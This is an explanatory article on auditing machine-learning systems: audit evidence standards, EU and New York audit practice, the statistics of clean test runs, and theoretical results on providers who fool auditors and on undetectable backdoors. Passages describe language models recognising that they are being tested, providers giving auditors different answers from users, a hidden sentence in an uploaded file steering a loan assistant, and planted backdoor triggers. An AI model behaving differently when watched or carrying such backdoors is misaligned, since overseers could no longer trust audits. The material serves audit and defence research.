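# Auditing machine-learning systems: what evidence can be obtained from weights, activations and prompts

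## What an audit is and what a machine-learning system is made of

An audit of a machine-learning system is an independent, evidence-based check of a claim about that system against a stated standard. The claim might be that a hiring tool treats applicants of different ethnic groups alike, or that a bank's chat assistant never passes one customer's details to another. Independent auditors have long checked company accounts similarly, as inspectors do aircraft and food. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) judge in *Frontier AI Auditing* that third parties scrutinise machine-learning systems less rigorously than consumer products, financial statements or food supply chains.

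A machine-learning system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data. In older software, a programmer writes the rules and a reviewer can read them. A large language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, consists mainly of billions of numbers set during training, and no one can tell what it will answer just by reading them. An auditor therefore has to know what parts the system has, which of them leave records, and who keeps those records.

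### Audits and audit evidence

The most widely used definition of an audit comes from the International Organization for Standardization. Its guidelines for auditing management systems (ISO, 2026) define an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for gathering objective evidence and evaluating it to determine how far the audited organisation meets a set of requirements, called the audit criteria. An audit needs such criteria, so the claim "Our assistant is safe" can be audited only after someone has written down what the assistant must and must not do.

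Testing, monitoring and certification overlap with auditing, and people often use the words interchangeably. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines testing as determining a characteristic of an object by a set procedure. A score of 92% on a list of medical questions, for example, would be a test result. It becomes audit evidence when someone independent assesses whether it supports the developer's claim that the system is fit for a clinic. Certification is a third party's formal statement, based on earlier checks, that the object meets the requirements. Brundage and colleagues describe monitoring as ongoing observation that should catch changes which might invalidate an earlier audit's conclusions.

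Auditors vary in how independent they are of the company they audit. ISO also counts a company's review of itself as an audit (first-party), along with a customer's review of a supplier (second-party), and reserves "third-party" for audits by independent auditing organisations and public authorities. Cen and Alur, in *Access and Evidence in AI Auditing*, further distinguish outside auditors who have financial ties to the company from those who don't. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) point out in *Can AI be Auditable?* that internal audits help developers find faults early, but that outsiders give them little credence, partly because companies rarely publish the results. They also distinguish auditability from explainability. A system is auditable if an independent party can systematically check it against a standard, even if nobody can explain how it reaches its answers.

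Audit evidence is the information an auditor relies on for a finding. The PCAOB, the regulator that oversees auditors of listed companies in the United States, defines it in *AS 1105* as all the information behind the auditor's conclusions, including information that contradicts management's claims. The PCAOB requires this evidence to be sufficient, relevant and reliable.

Relevance is how closely the evidence bears on the claim. It depends on the check's design, timing and level of detail. If the bank in the example changed models in June, transcripts from March are only weakly relevant to the present assistant. An average error rate for all customers cannot settle a claim about one group.

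Evidence is generally more reliable when the auditor obtains it directly rather than through others, when it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company rather than inside it, and when it is an original document rather than a copy. Logs that the auditor pulls from the server are therefore better evidence than a spreadsheet that the bank prepared.

Sufficiency refers to the quantity of evidence. The auditor needs more evidence as the risk rises and less corroboration as the quality of the evidence improves, but the PCAOB adds that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. If the bank chose which transcripts to provide, for example, having ten thousand of them does not correct for that selection.

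The PCAOB wrote these rules for accounts, but their wording does not restrict evidence to documents. Numbers from inside a neural network can qualify if they are relevant, reliable and sufficient for the finding. In August, IAASB (2026), the board that sets international auditing standards, proposed a new definition of audit evidence for digital settings, with comments due by December 15. The board kept to general principles rather than writing rules for particular technologies.

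### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer types "Can you refund my overdraft fee?" into the bank's assistant. The bank's software puts a system prompt in front of the question, with standing instructions on matters such as tone, refund limits and forbidden topics. It may also add the earlier conversation, a passage from the fee policy and the result of a lookup in the customer's account. All of this together, including the question, is the prompt context. The customer sees only the conversation, and the full context is lost when the call ends unless somebody logs it.

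A tokeniser then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025) gives an example in which the tokens "Hello", "world" and "!" become 7592, 2088 and 999. The vocabulary is a permanent file. The token numbers are discarded after the call, but anyone with the tokeniser and the exact text can reproduce them.

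Next, the model converts each token number into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents an item so that similar items lie close together. It looks up the embedding in a table with one row per vocabulary entry, so token 7592 always gets the same row. The model learns this table in training, as *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) explains, so the table is part of the weights, the stored numbers that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. The bank may also use embeddings outside the language model, to find the right passage of its fee policy. In that case, a separate model turns each passage into a single embedding, the bank keeps these in a database, and the system fetches the passage whose embedding is nearest to that of the customer's question. These passage embeddings stay on disk after the answer is sent.

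The token embeddings pass through a stack of layers, each with two main parts. The first, attention, lets a position in the text draw on other positions. The model multiplies the list of numbers at each position by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query at one position with the keys at the others, and the better the match, the more of the corresponding value it mixes in. In symbols, the result is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V contain all the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns the match scores into shares that add up to one. The second part, a feed-forward network, processes each position separately. Each layer's output has the same shape as its input, so developers can stack dozens of layers.

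An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer and one token position. A 1,000-token prompt in an 80-layer model yields 80,000 activations, each perhaps thousands of numbers long. Activations are specific to one request, unlike the weights, which are the same for every customer. They sit in the processor's memory, where other data soon overwrites them. Some intermediate results last a little longer. *SLIM* (2026) describes how serving systems store the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache in the graphics processor's memory, so that the model need not recompute them for each new token.

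After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of token i is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all tokens j, where zᵢ is the score of token i. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The software can always take the most likely token, which *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) lists as greedy decoding, or it can draw a token at random according to the probabilities. It appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the procedure until the model produces an end marker or the answer reaches a length limit. With random drawing, the same question can get different answers, so a transcript shows only one of the possible answers. The probabilities are discarded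 along with the activations unless someone saves them.

An auditor who has the same weights, the complete prompt context and the recorded answer can run the text through the model again to recompute activations and probabilities that were not saved, apart from small numerical differences between machines. The auditor can't do this if the provider has deleted the old weights, or if the bank's log kept the customer's message but not the account record.

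### Who holds which part

Few organisations own every part of a machine-learning system. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh describe a customer-service chatbot in which one organisation supplies the model, another hosts it, a developer adds safety filters and specialist knowledge, and the user's settings and messages also affect how it behaves. Each party generally sees and controls only the part it manages.

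In the bank's case, the model provider holds the weights and, while a request runs, the activations, and it may also apply its own filters. The bank, as application developer, holds the system prompt, the document database with its embeddings, and the connection to customer accounts. The customer sees the conversation on the screen. If the bank downloads a model with public weights and runs it on its own machines, it also has access to the weights and activations, though Neumann and Singh warn that the software around an open model can remain as opaque as before.

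They give a case in which responsibility is spread across several components. An employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed" to a company's support chatbot. A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a mental-health crisis, and a language model writes a crisis response on that basis. The employee was remarking on a bad day, but the exchange results in a formal report. An audit of the language model alone would find that it responded sensibly to its input.

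### Kinds of access

What an auditor can learn depends on what the holders of these parts will open up. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, supply the usual terms:

- **Black-box access** lets the auditor send inputs and see outputs, and nothing else.
- **White-box access** opens the weights and activations to inspection, and lets the auditor modify the model or train it further.
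- **Outside-the-box access** covers the material around the model: training data, code, documentation, internal test results and details of deployment.

A provider might also grant intermediate access. It could release token probabilities but no activations, which Casper and colleagues class as grey-box access, or let auditors run any analysis on the model through a controlled interface that prevents them from copying the weights.

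Outside-the-box access complements the other two kinds but cannot replace them, because an auditor who has every training document but cannot query the model cannot test it. Even a paying customer, such as a bank that rents its model over the internet, usually has only black-box access to the model. A journalist with an account at the bank has black-box access to the whole assistant, including its filters, and cannot tell which part produced an answer. How much access an audit needs is disputed. Cen and Alur recommend black-box access as the minimum, while Brundage and colleagues propose giving every audit one of four assurance levels, according to how much the auditor had to take on trust.

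### Training, and models with planted flaws

The weights get their values in two main stages. In pretraining, the developer starts with random weights and runs a very large amount of text through the model, which predicts each next token. The training program measures how much probability the model gave to the token that followed, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise it. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, chosen set of material, such as example conversations or answers that people have rated, to turn a general text predictor into an assistant with a particular style and limits. Both stages change the same weights, and the finished file doesn't record which example caused which change.

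No one has a full list of what a model has learned, which makes auditing methods hard to grade. When a method finds nothing wrong with an ordinary model, the model may be sound or the method may have missed a flaw. Researchers therefore test methods on model organisms, which are models they deliberately train to have a known flaw, such as a hidden goal or a habit of flattering the user. The term comes from biology, where fruit flies and mice stand in for organisms that are harder to study. Researchers can measure how often a method finds the known flaw, and they can count false alarms by running it on an unaltered copy of the model. However, a flaw that researchers add by brief fine-tuning may be easier to detect than one that arose by accident over the whole of training.

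An auditor can draw on four sources inside or immediately around the model, and each suits a different kind of question.

| Source | Who holds it, and for how long | A question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model provider, or anyone who has downloaded an open model; until deletion | Is the model in service the one that the developer tested, or has someone changed it since? |
| Embeddings | The provider, in the model's lookup table; the application developer, in a document database | Does the system group people or documents by a trait that it should not use? |
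| Activations | Whoever runs the model; only while it runs, unless someone saves or recomputes them | Did the model register something, such as signs of a test, that its answer left out? |
| Prompt context | Mostly the application developer; as long as the logs last | Which instruction, document or message led to this answer? |

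## Why document reviews, control tests and samples are not enough

Suppose the bank also runs a loan assistant. Applicants upload payslips and bank statements and explain why they need the money, and the assistant recommends approval, refusal or referral to a loan officer. The bank rents the underlying language model from a provider and has written its lending policy into the system prompt, including a rule that monthly debt repayments may not exceed 40% of income. The bank claims that the assistant applies this policy to every applicant, regardless of ethnic group, and an auditor has to check the claim.

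Most auditors would begin with their profession's standard procedures. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) lists these as inspecting records, observing a process, questioning people who know it, getting confirmation from third parties and independently re-performing a procedure. Accountants developed them for ledgers and approval workflows, which keep working the same way unless somebody changes them. The paper examines how auditors used these procedures under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms and search engines to commission an independent audit every year. The platforms' recommender systems, which choose what each user sees, learn from data as language models do, so their auditors face many of the same difficulties as auditors of language models.

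### The loan assistant under the usual procedures

The auditor reads the lending policy, the system prompt and the model's documentation. In older loan software, the 40% limit would be a line of code, and the auditor could check how it is applied by reading that line. In the assistant, the limit is a sentence in the prompt, which the model usually follows. The documents establish what the bank wanted, but not how the model will treat an applicant at 39% whose payslip is in Polish or whose income changes from month to month.

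A system's own explanations don't fill this gap. Solarova and colleagues cite earlier research which found that TikTok attached the explanation "You commented on similar videos" to 34% of the videos it showed to certain test accounts, even though those accounts had never commented on anything.

Next, the auditor follows one application from upload to decision and tests the controls along the way. For example, a loan officer must confirm every refusal, and two managers must approve any change to the system prompt. The auditor assumes that the assistant stays the same unless someone at the bank changes it. But if the bank calls the model by a general name instead of a fixed version, the provider can replace the weights without any entry appearing in the bank's change log. And a record of 4,000 clicks shows that officers confirmed the refusals, but not that they would have noticed a wrong one.

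When the accounting firm KPMG audited TikTok, it had to judge whether users' settings altered their recommendations throughout the audited period. KPMG reported that it could not do so because it lacked sufficient evidence on all the changes to the recommender systems.

An auditor re-performs a decision by entering a past application again and comparing the results. Recalculating depreciation from the same inputs should give the same figure to the penny, but the assistant may answer differently because the software can draw tokens at random. If it approves a borderline application in 80% of runs and refuses it in 20%, two runs will disagree 32% of the time, even though nobody has changed anything. A single rerun therefore can't prove either a fault or consistency.

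If the software always takes the most likely token, there is no random draw, but rounding can still change the answer. Processors store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition matters. With three significant figures, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1000. If the processor adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. Providers process requests from many customers in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of addition. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, they can change which token scores highest, and all the later text then builds on a different word. An applicant's result can therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment. Because a single re-run is not enough to detect this, the auditor can run the application many times and report how often each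 answer comes up, or ask the provider for a slower set-up that fixes the order of calculation.

Auditors also sample transactions. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) compared the audit reports of large platforms and found that the accounting firm EY published the clearest sampling rule. EY tested 25 items when there were more than 250, and 10% of them, but at least five, when there were fewer. If it found an exception among the 25, it tested at least 15 more. At the bank, that could mean checking 25 of 60,000 loan decisions. This is a reasonable way to check whether managers signed a form, because a broken signing procedure usually fails often. But a learned system may work for nearly everyone and fail on a rare combination of inputs. If a fault affects one application in a thousand, a random sample of 25 has a more than 97% chance of missing it.

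A larger sample would help find that fault, but past decisions cover only what people have already sent. Suppose the assistant approves any application whose attached file contains a hidden sentence telling it to do so. Until somebody submits such a file, no record will show the fault. The records may also omit applicants who gave up after a discouraging chat, if the bank logs only completed applications. Sekwenz and colleagues describe a similar gap on platforms, where a sample drawn after moderation leaves out content the platform has already removed.

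The auditor has to rely on the provider for evidence about the model itself. The provider may withhold the weights and training data and supply only a security certificate, a summary of its tests and a report from its own auditor. That report is useful only if it covers the version the bank uses and the bank's purpose in using it. Good access controls at the provider's data centre do not affect how the model reads Polish payslips, and the provider has probably never tested the model with this bank's prompt. The auditor cannot fill these gaps by inspecting the model, because the bank has only black-box access to it.

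### Hiring audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, goes further than a document review by requiring a measurement of outcomes. Employers that use automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor calculate an impact ratio for each race and gender category and must publish the results. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) explains that this ratio is the category's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any category. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75.

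Cen and Alur note that the city's rules call for historical data, which can sometimes come from other employers' use of the same tool. This would be like judging the loan assistant on applicants to other banks, which use different prompts and policies. The rules also don't specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect, how to interpret it, or whether the audit covers only the tool or the whole hiring process.

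Employers have published few audits. Only 19 appeared in the law's first six months, and Gerchick and colleagues (2025) could find 44 reports covering 116 bias audits by early November 2024. It is hard to know how many are missing because an employer that publishes nothing may be breaking the law or may not use such a tool.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff found 17 instances of potential non-compliance among 32 companies, where the city's enforcement department had found one. The department had particular difficulty when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. An inspector who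 relies on published documents is unlikely to find a tool that none of them mentions.

### Platform audits in the European Union

The Digital Services Act has produced far more material. Nineteen platforms and search engines published first-round audit reports in late 2024, and EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 audits (Albert 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). Solarova and colleagues read four of these reports closely and compared how the auditors checked the same three duties.

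| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the recommender works | Compared outputs before and after changing the options | Confirmed that the option existed and was easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
| Show minors no advertising based on profiling | Reported "reasonable accuracy" in telling minors from adults, without figures | Accepted the age that users stated | Gave no opinion on the broader duty to protect minors, because of an EU investigation |
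| Allow no advertising that targets people by sensitive data | Checked that advertisers could not select such categories | Noted that the advertiser was responsible by contract | Tested a filter for forbidden keywords |

The advertising system could pass every check on sensitive data and still reach people with a certain illness or political view by inferring these from their behaviour. Similarly, the loan assistant could treat ethnic groups differently by relying on postcodes or first names, even if its prompt forbids any mention of ethnicity. Solarova and colleagues also found that audits that admitted their limits tended to reach worse conclusions about the company. TikTok received a negative conclusion because KPMG acknowledged that evidence was missing, while YouTube received positive conclusions on claims that no published statistics supported. However, Solarova and colleagues could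 read only the public versions of the audits, and the confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests.

Many auditors also avoided defining what the law required. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) found that EY's report on Facebook mostly repeated the legal text as the audit criteria, adding the company's own definitions where it had them. For example, Facebook defined "without undue delay" as within 72 hours for handling users' complaints. The law also requires platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. Campaigners had complained that Facebook's version did not stay switched on, but EY didn't mention the problem. Holznagel suspects this was because EY had never worked out what an effective choice would require. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms on a rule about influencers' advertising and found that auditors judged all eight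 compliant, although they understood the duty differently and tested it with differing rigour.

EY examined some aspects of the algorithms but gave no assurance on their design, operation or monitoring. It included the same disclaimer in its report on Google Play for the year to May 2025 (Google, 2025), explaining that algorithms may not consistently work as intended. Holznagel regards this as a reason to test them. The disclaimer matters because readers can easily mistake a positive opinion for an endorsement of the system.

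Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that every first-round audit except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions, and that 19 of the 21 services with published second-round reports received a negative overall opinion. One negative conclusion is enough to make the overall opinion negative, so a negative opinion doesn't necessarily mean widespread failure. KPMG, which audits several of these platforms, counted conclusions on individual obligations and found that the positive share had risen from 72% to 79% and the negative share had fallen from 11% to 6% (KPMG, 2026). The platforms may have improved, but since they set many of the benchmarks, the figures alone can't show by how much.

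Auditors reached no conclusion on some obligations. *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), by the auditor BDO, covers 75 requirements and reaches a positive conclusion, with or without comments, on 51. BDO gave no conclusion on ten because the European Commission was investigating them. For the other 14, no relevant events had occurred, so BDO assessed only the design of the processes. X had hired BDO to replace FTI Consulting, the only auditor in the first round to give negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. Albert sees the switch as a sign that platforms can replace an inconvenient auditor with a more deferential one.

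These audits were weak partly because the auditors were cautious and depended on their clients, and better methods would not fix that. The Act entitles auditors to all relevant data, and they are free to test algorithms. FTI went further than its competitors under the same law, for example by running readability tests on X's terms and conditions. Solarova and colleagues recommend that auditors simulate users and record how the system responds, which would address several of the gaps even without access to the weights.

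The issue now directly concerns language models, because in August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), which brings it under the annual audit duty. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call the 2026 risk reports legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand, and have built a searchable library to help people use them.

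### Professional standards and banking guidance

Professional bodies have mostly extended their existing methods to AI. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard from 2023, covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews through which it governs AI. ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify these management systems. The Institute of Internal Auditors and ISACA, which represents IT auditors, have also issued guidance on auditing AI that focuses on governance, risk and controls. A bank can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001 and still have a loan assistant that treats some applicants unfairly, because the certificate covers how the bank manages AI, not the decisions each system makes.

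American banking regulators' guidance deals more directly with the models themselves. From 2011 their main guidance was the supervisory letter SR 11-7, which they replaced in April 2026 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It recommends that banks examine whether a model's design is sound, compare its outputs with what later happened, and keep monitoring it in use. If a model's theory is hard to evaluate, measures of interpretability or comparisons with other models may be more practical. For loans, the comparison with later events has a well-known gap, because the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

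The regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from the new guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a conventional statistical credit score but not the language model in the loan assistant, so the bank has to work out suitable controls for that model under its general risk management. Even where the guidance applies, it is not binding, and the regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC, which regulates national banks, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and said that the agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI.

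In SR 26-2, the regulators acknowledge that vendors of purchased models may withhold code, data or methods, but still advise banks to understand a model's design, development data and performance, and to keep checking its results. This advice is sensible, but a bank can follow it only as far as the vendor's disclosures and its own tests allow.

### What ordinary audits can still establish

Many failures of machine-learning systems are organisational, and ordinary audit methods suit them well. For example, someone releases a new version without approval, a former contractor keeps access to the weights, or a complaint about a refused loan sits unread for months. To check change management at the bank, an auditor can compare every version of the model and prompt in service with the approvals and test results, provided that the log is complete and unaltered. To check access rights, they can compare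 the accounts that can edit the system prompt with the current staff list. They can also trace a sample of complaints through to the investigation and the fix, and read the board's minutes to see whether directors received the test results. A sample of 25 is often reasonable here, because the auditor is testing whether people followed a procedure.

The auditor can also read the contract with the provider. It should let the bank stay on a fixed version, require notice before the provider changes or withdraws that version, and give the bank the right to test a replacement first. Without these terms, the bank's change management can't protect it from an unannounced update.

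Internal auditors can cover all of this. American regulators advise that a bank's internal auditors should generally assess whether model risk management is rigorous and effective, and leave model validation to others. The same division would suit a company that develops AI. Its internal auditors could check whether the safety team ran every test the company had promised to run before a release, whether the board saw the same results as the researchers, and whether a manager overrode a failed test. They would not need to interpret activations to do this, and they could see confidential records that the company would hesitate to show an outsider.

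Internal auditors are still employees, but they would be more independent if they reported to the board instead of the managers whose releases they review. They would also need technical colleagues to judge whether the tests are adequate. If the company tests for unfair lending only in English, for instance, an internal audit could confirm that staff ran every test on time and still not reveal that the model mishandles applications in Polish.

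## What can be proved with and without seeing inside

An auditor can also run tests if past records are inadequate. Suppose they resend 10,000 messages chosen at random from the traffic of the bank's chat assistant, and the assistant never reveals another customer's details. Its failure rate may still be above zero, but a short calculation gives the highest rate compatible with the result.

### How much a clean test run proves

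Let p be the share of requests on which the assistant fails. One random request passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent requests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that would still give a run with no failures 5% of the time, the auditor solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher, more than 95% of such runs would contain at least one failure.

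If 10,000 tests produce no leaks, the 95% upper confidence limit on the leak rate is 0.03%. At a million requests a day, that allows up to 300 leaks a day, though the true number may be zero. Lowering the limit to one leak a day would take three million tests with no leaks. A single leak among the 10,000 tests would raise the limit from 300 to about 470 leaks a day. For EY's samples of 25, the exact formula gives a limit of about 11%.

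Whether a clean run counts as a pass also depends on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test in which the starting assumption acts as a legal presumption. Suppose the standard allows one leak per 10,000 requests. If the auditor presumes that the bank complies, 10,000 clean tests give no reason to think otherwise, and the bank passes. If the bank has to prove compliance, 10,000 clean tests are too few, because an assistant that leaks at exactly the permitted rate would pass all of them 37% of the time. The bank would need about 30,000 clean tests.

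All of this assumes that the test requests are independent draws from the requests the assistant will receive in use, which is hard to arrange. Godinot's doctoral thesis on auditing deceptive providers, *Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box*, points out that neither the auditor nor the provider has an explicit description of the user population, and that methods for detecting a change in it mostly catch changes somebody anticipated. Suppose 2% of the bank's requests are in Polish, the assistant leaks in one in ten of those, and every test message is in English. The assistant will leak 2,000 times a day, and no number of English tests will reveal those leaks.

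Suppose instead that a rare trigger, one particular string of 12 letters and digits, makes the assistant open any account. There are nearly five billion billion such strings, so random tests won't hit the right one. The 3/n limit is still correct, because it applies to the average over ordinary requests and ordinary customers almost never type the string. But someone who knows the string can succeed every time.

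### When the provider recognises the audit

So far we have assumed that the provider is honest. Godinot defines an audit as manipulated if the auditor and the users would get different answers for at least one input. A provider could recognise an auditor by its use of public test questions, its internet address or its pattern of queries. A language model may also detect on its own that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that current regulatory practice requires auditors to give platforms notice, so a platform could run a more lenient moderation model until the audit is over.

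In one suspected case, according to Godinot, researchers caught Meta in 2025 using a version of Llama 4 tuned to please voters on LMArena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' preferences, while releasing a different version to the public. Meta never conceded this. In another suspected case, researchers found that TikTok's data service for researchers lacked some videos available on its website.

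An auditor comparing approval rates for two groups of loan applicants checks whether the provider's answers are fair, meaning the two rates are equal or nearly so, and believable, meaning an honest provider could plausibly have given them. Godinot calls the set of believable models the auditor's prior, and proves that a provider who knows this prior can always pass. Some answers must be both fair and believable, because otherwise the auditor could have concluded that the provider was unfair without asking anything. The provider gives the auditor answers from this overlap while still serving the biased model to customers. An auditor who relies on a published test set or a public reference model therefore has no protection against such a provider.

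An auditor with private labelled data can sometimes detect a provider that alters its model's answers to fake equal approval rates across groups. Suppose the auditor holds 1,000 past applications that the provider has never seen, 500 from each group, and knows that 300 applicants in the first group and 200 in the second deserved approval. Any set of answers with equal approval rates must be wrong on at least 100 of these applications, or 10%. If good models have a lower error rate than that, the auditor can reject any answers with an error rate of 10% or more and will catch every provider that fakes equal rates. If good models are wrong 20% of the time, the auditor has to tolerate about 20%, and a provider can pass off its altered answers as ordinary mistakes.

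The method has no chance of detecting faked answers if 250 applicants in each group deserved approval, because the smallest change that makes biased answers look fair leaves them no further from the auditor's records than before. Yet this is the clearest case of discrimination, since equally deserving groups are treated differently. The auditor also can't distinguish a provider that fakes equal approval rates from one that gives its customers equal rates with some loss of accuracy. Godinot excludes that case by assuming that an honest provider's answers are always believable.

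He and his co-authors tested the idea on models that predict employment from US census data and models that recognise features in photographs of celebrities. To simulate a cheating provider, they applied four existing methods for making a model fairer, but only to the answers the auditor would see. This hid gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. As they increased the auditor's data from 100 to 5,000 records, the gap a provider could hide shrank to zero for recognising a smile, but not for predicting employment or recognising "high cheekbones". The labels for those two tasks are noisier, so a provider can more easily explain away altered answers.

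Knowing what type of model the provider uses may not help an auditor choose better questions. Godinot considers a provider that answers truthfully during the audit, then switches to another model of the same type that gives the same answers to every audit question. He proves that if the type is flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers, no choice of questions beats a random sample. The difference in approval rates between two groups can be anywhere from −100 to +100 points, a range of 200. After the auditor has queried 1% of each group, two models that agree on all those queries can still be 198 points apart on this measure. He extends the result to models that can memorise an audit set and still perform well elsewhere, as many large modern models can.

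### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A provider can also hide a backdoor in the model itself, which lets anyone with a secret key change the model's output by slightly altering the input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The classifier does well on the bank's test data, but the company sells applicants advice on which trivial details to change, such as the last digits of the amount requested, to guarantee approval.

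They proved that such a backdoor can be undetectable by any efficient method, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. An efficient detector would also solve a problem that cryptographers believe to be intractable. What they proved depends on the auditor's access:

| Auditor's access | Models covered | Result | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Any classifier | Without the key, the auditor can't find a single input on which the backdoored model differs from the original | One-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
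| Full weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer, trained by a method called random Fourier features | The auditor can't tell a backdoored network from an honest one | Certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard |
| Full weights and training data | Random networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero | The same | It is hard to find a planted clique, a fully connected group hidden in a random network |

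The query-only result applies to the loan assistant's approvals and refusals, whatever model produces them, so black-box tests of accuracy and robustness can't rule out a backdoor in the assistant, however many the bank runs. The results for full weights are much narrower and don't cover large language models, which have dozens of layers, all changed by training.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend the white-box result to deep networks that meet three conditions: the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs are whole numbers within a range. In these networks, honest and backdoored weights have almost the same probability distribution, so even a detector with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart. The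 theorem does not cover commercial language models, because they learn their first layer, the embedding table. Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a 2024 result for a class of language models, but it relies on program obfuscation that is far from practical, and even the honest models in it must contain obfuscated code. They add that with the lattice-based backdoor from 2022, an outsider without the key can do better than its owner.

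An auditor with the full weights of a commercial language model cannot prove that the model has no backdoor, though nobody has proved that looking for one is hopeless.

How well a backdoor can be hidden from an auditor depends heavily on how it was inserted. An outsider who can only add mislabelled examples to the training data is less able to hide one than the provider is. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a backdoor inserted only through the labels of training examples can't keep its trigger rule secret in the cryptographic sense. If training can teach the rule to the model, an auditor with white-box access and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover it by repeating the training. In tests on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's and auditor's success rose together when the rule was learnable, and both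 stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. In practice, these examples are hard to get, because access to the weights doesn't provide any inputs that trigger the backdoor. The proof also doesn't cover a provider who edits the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers used in training.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that cleans a model's answers whether or not the model has a backdoor, and compares it to washing hands without first checking for germs. The defence is based on a 1980s method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program for addition gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 20 and 30, the user picks a random number, say 7, and has the program work out 20 + 7 and 30 − 7, then add the results, 27 and 23. Repeating this with other random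 numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. An attacker gains nothing by tampering with the program's answer to 20 + 30, because the user no longer relies on that answer.

Similar methods provably work for some machine-learning tasks. If the correct answers are close to a Fourier-heavy function, a class that includes shallow decision trees, the method yields an entire clean model. If they are close to a linear or polynomial function of the inputs, it yields a clean answer for one input at a time, more efficiently. Both versions need only queries, and their assumptions are about the correct answers, not the model, so a dishonest provider can't violate them. To use the linear version, however, the bank would have to know that good loan decisions are nearly linear in income, debt and so on. It is hard to see what the equivalent assumption would be for free-text replies.

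Simpler remedies are less secure. In the 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues analysed averaging a model's answers over slightly randomised copies of the input. This works if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor, but a provider who knows the noise level in advance can design a backdoor that evades it. A little further training may not help either, since they proved that a provider can convert any network into one that gives the same outputs but doesn't change under gradient descent, the usual training method.

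Another option is to check each input as it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. An attacker changes a function's output on one randomly chosen input, the trigger, while leaving the function almost unchanged elsewhere. The defender gets one input and the full description of a function, and has to decide whether the input is the trigger. The defender can win efficiently whenever the class of functions is efficiently learnable from examples. Christiano and colleagues proved that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for computer programs in general. Researchers don't yet know which of these cases a trained language model resembles.

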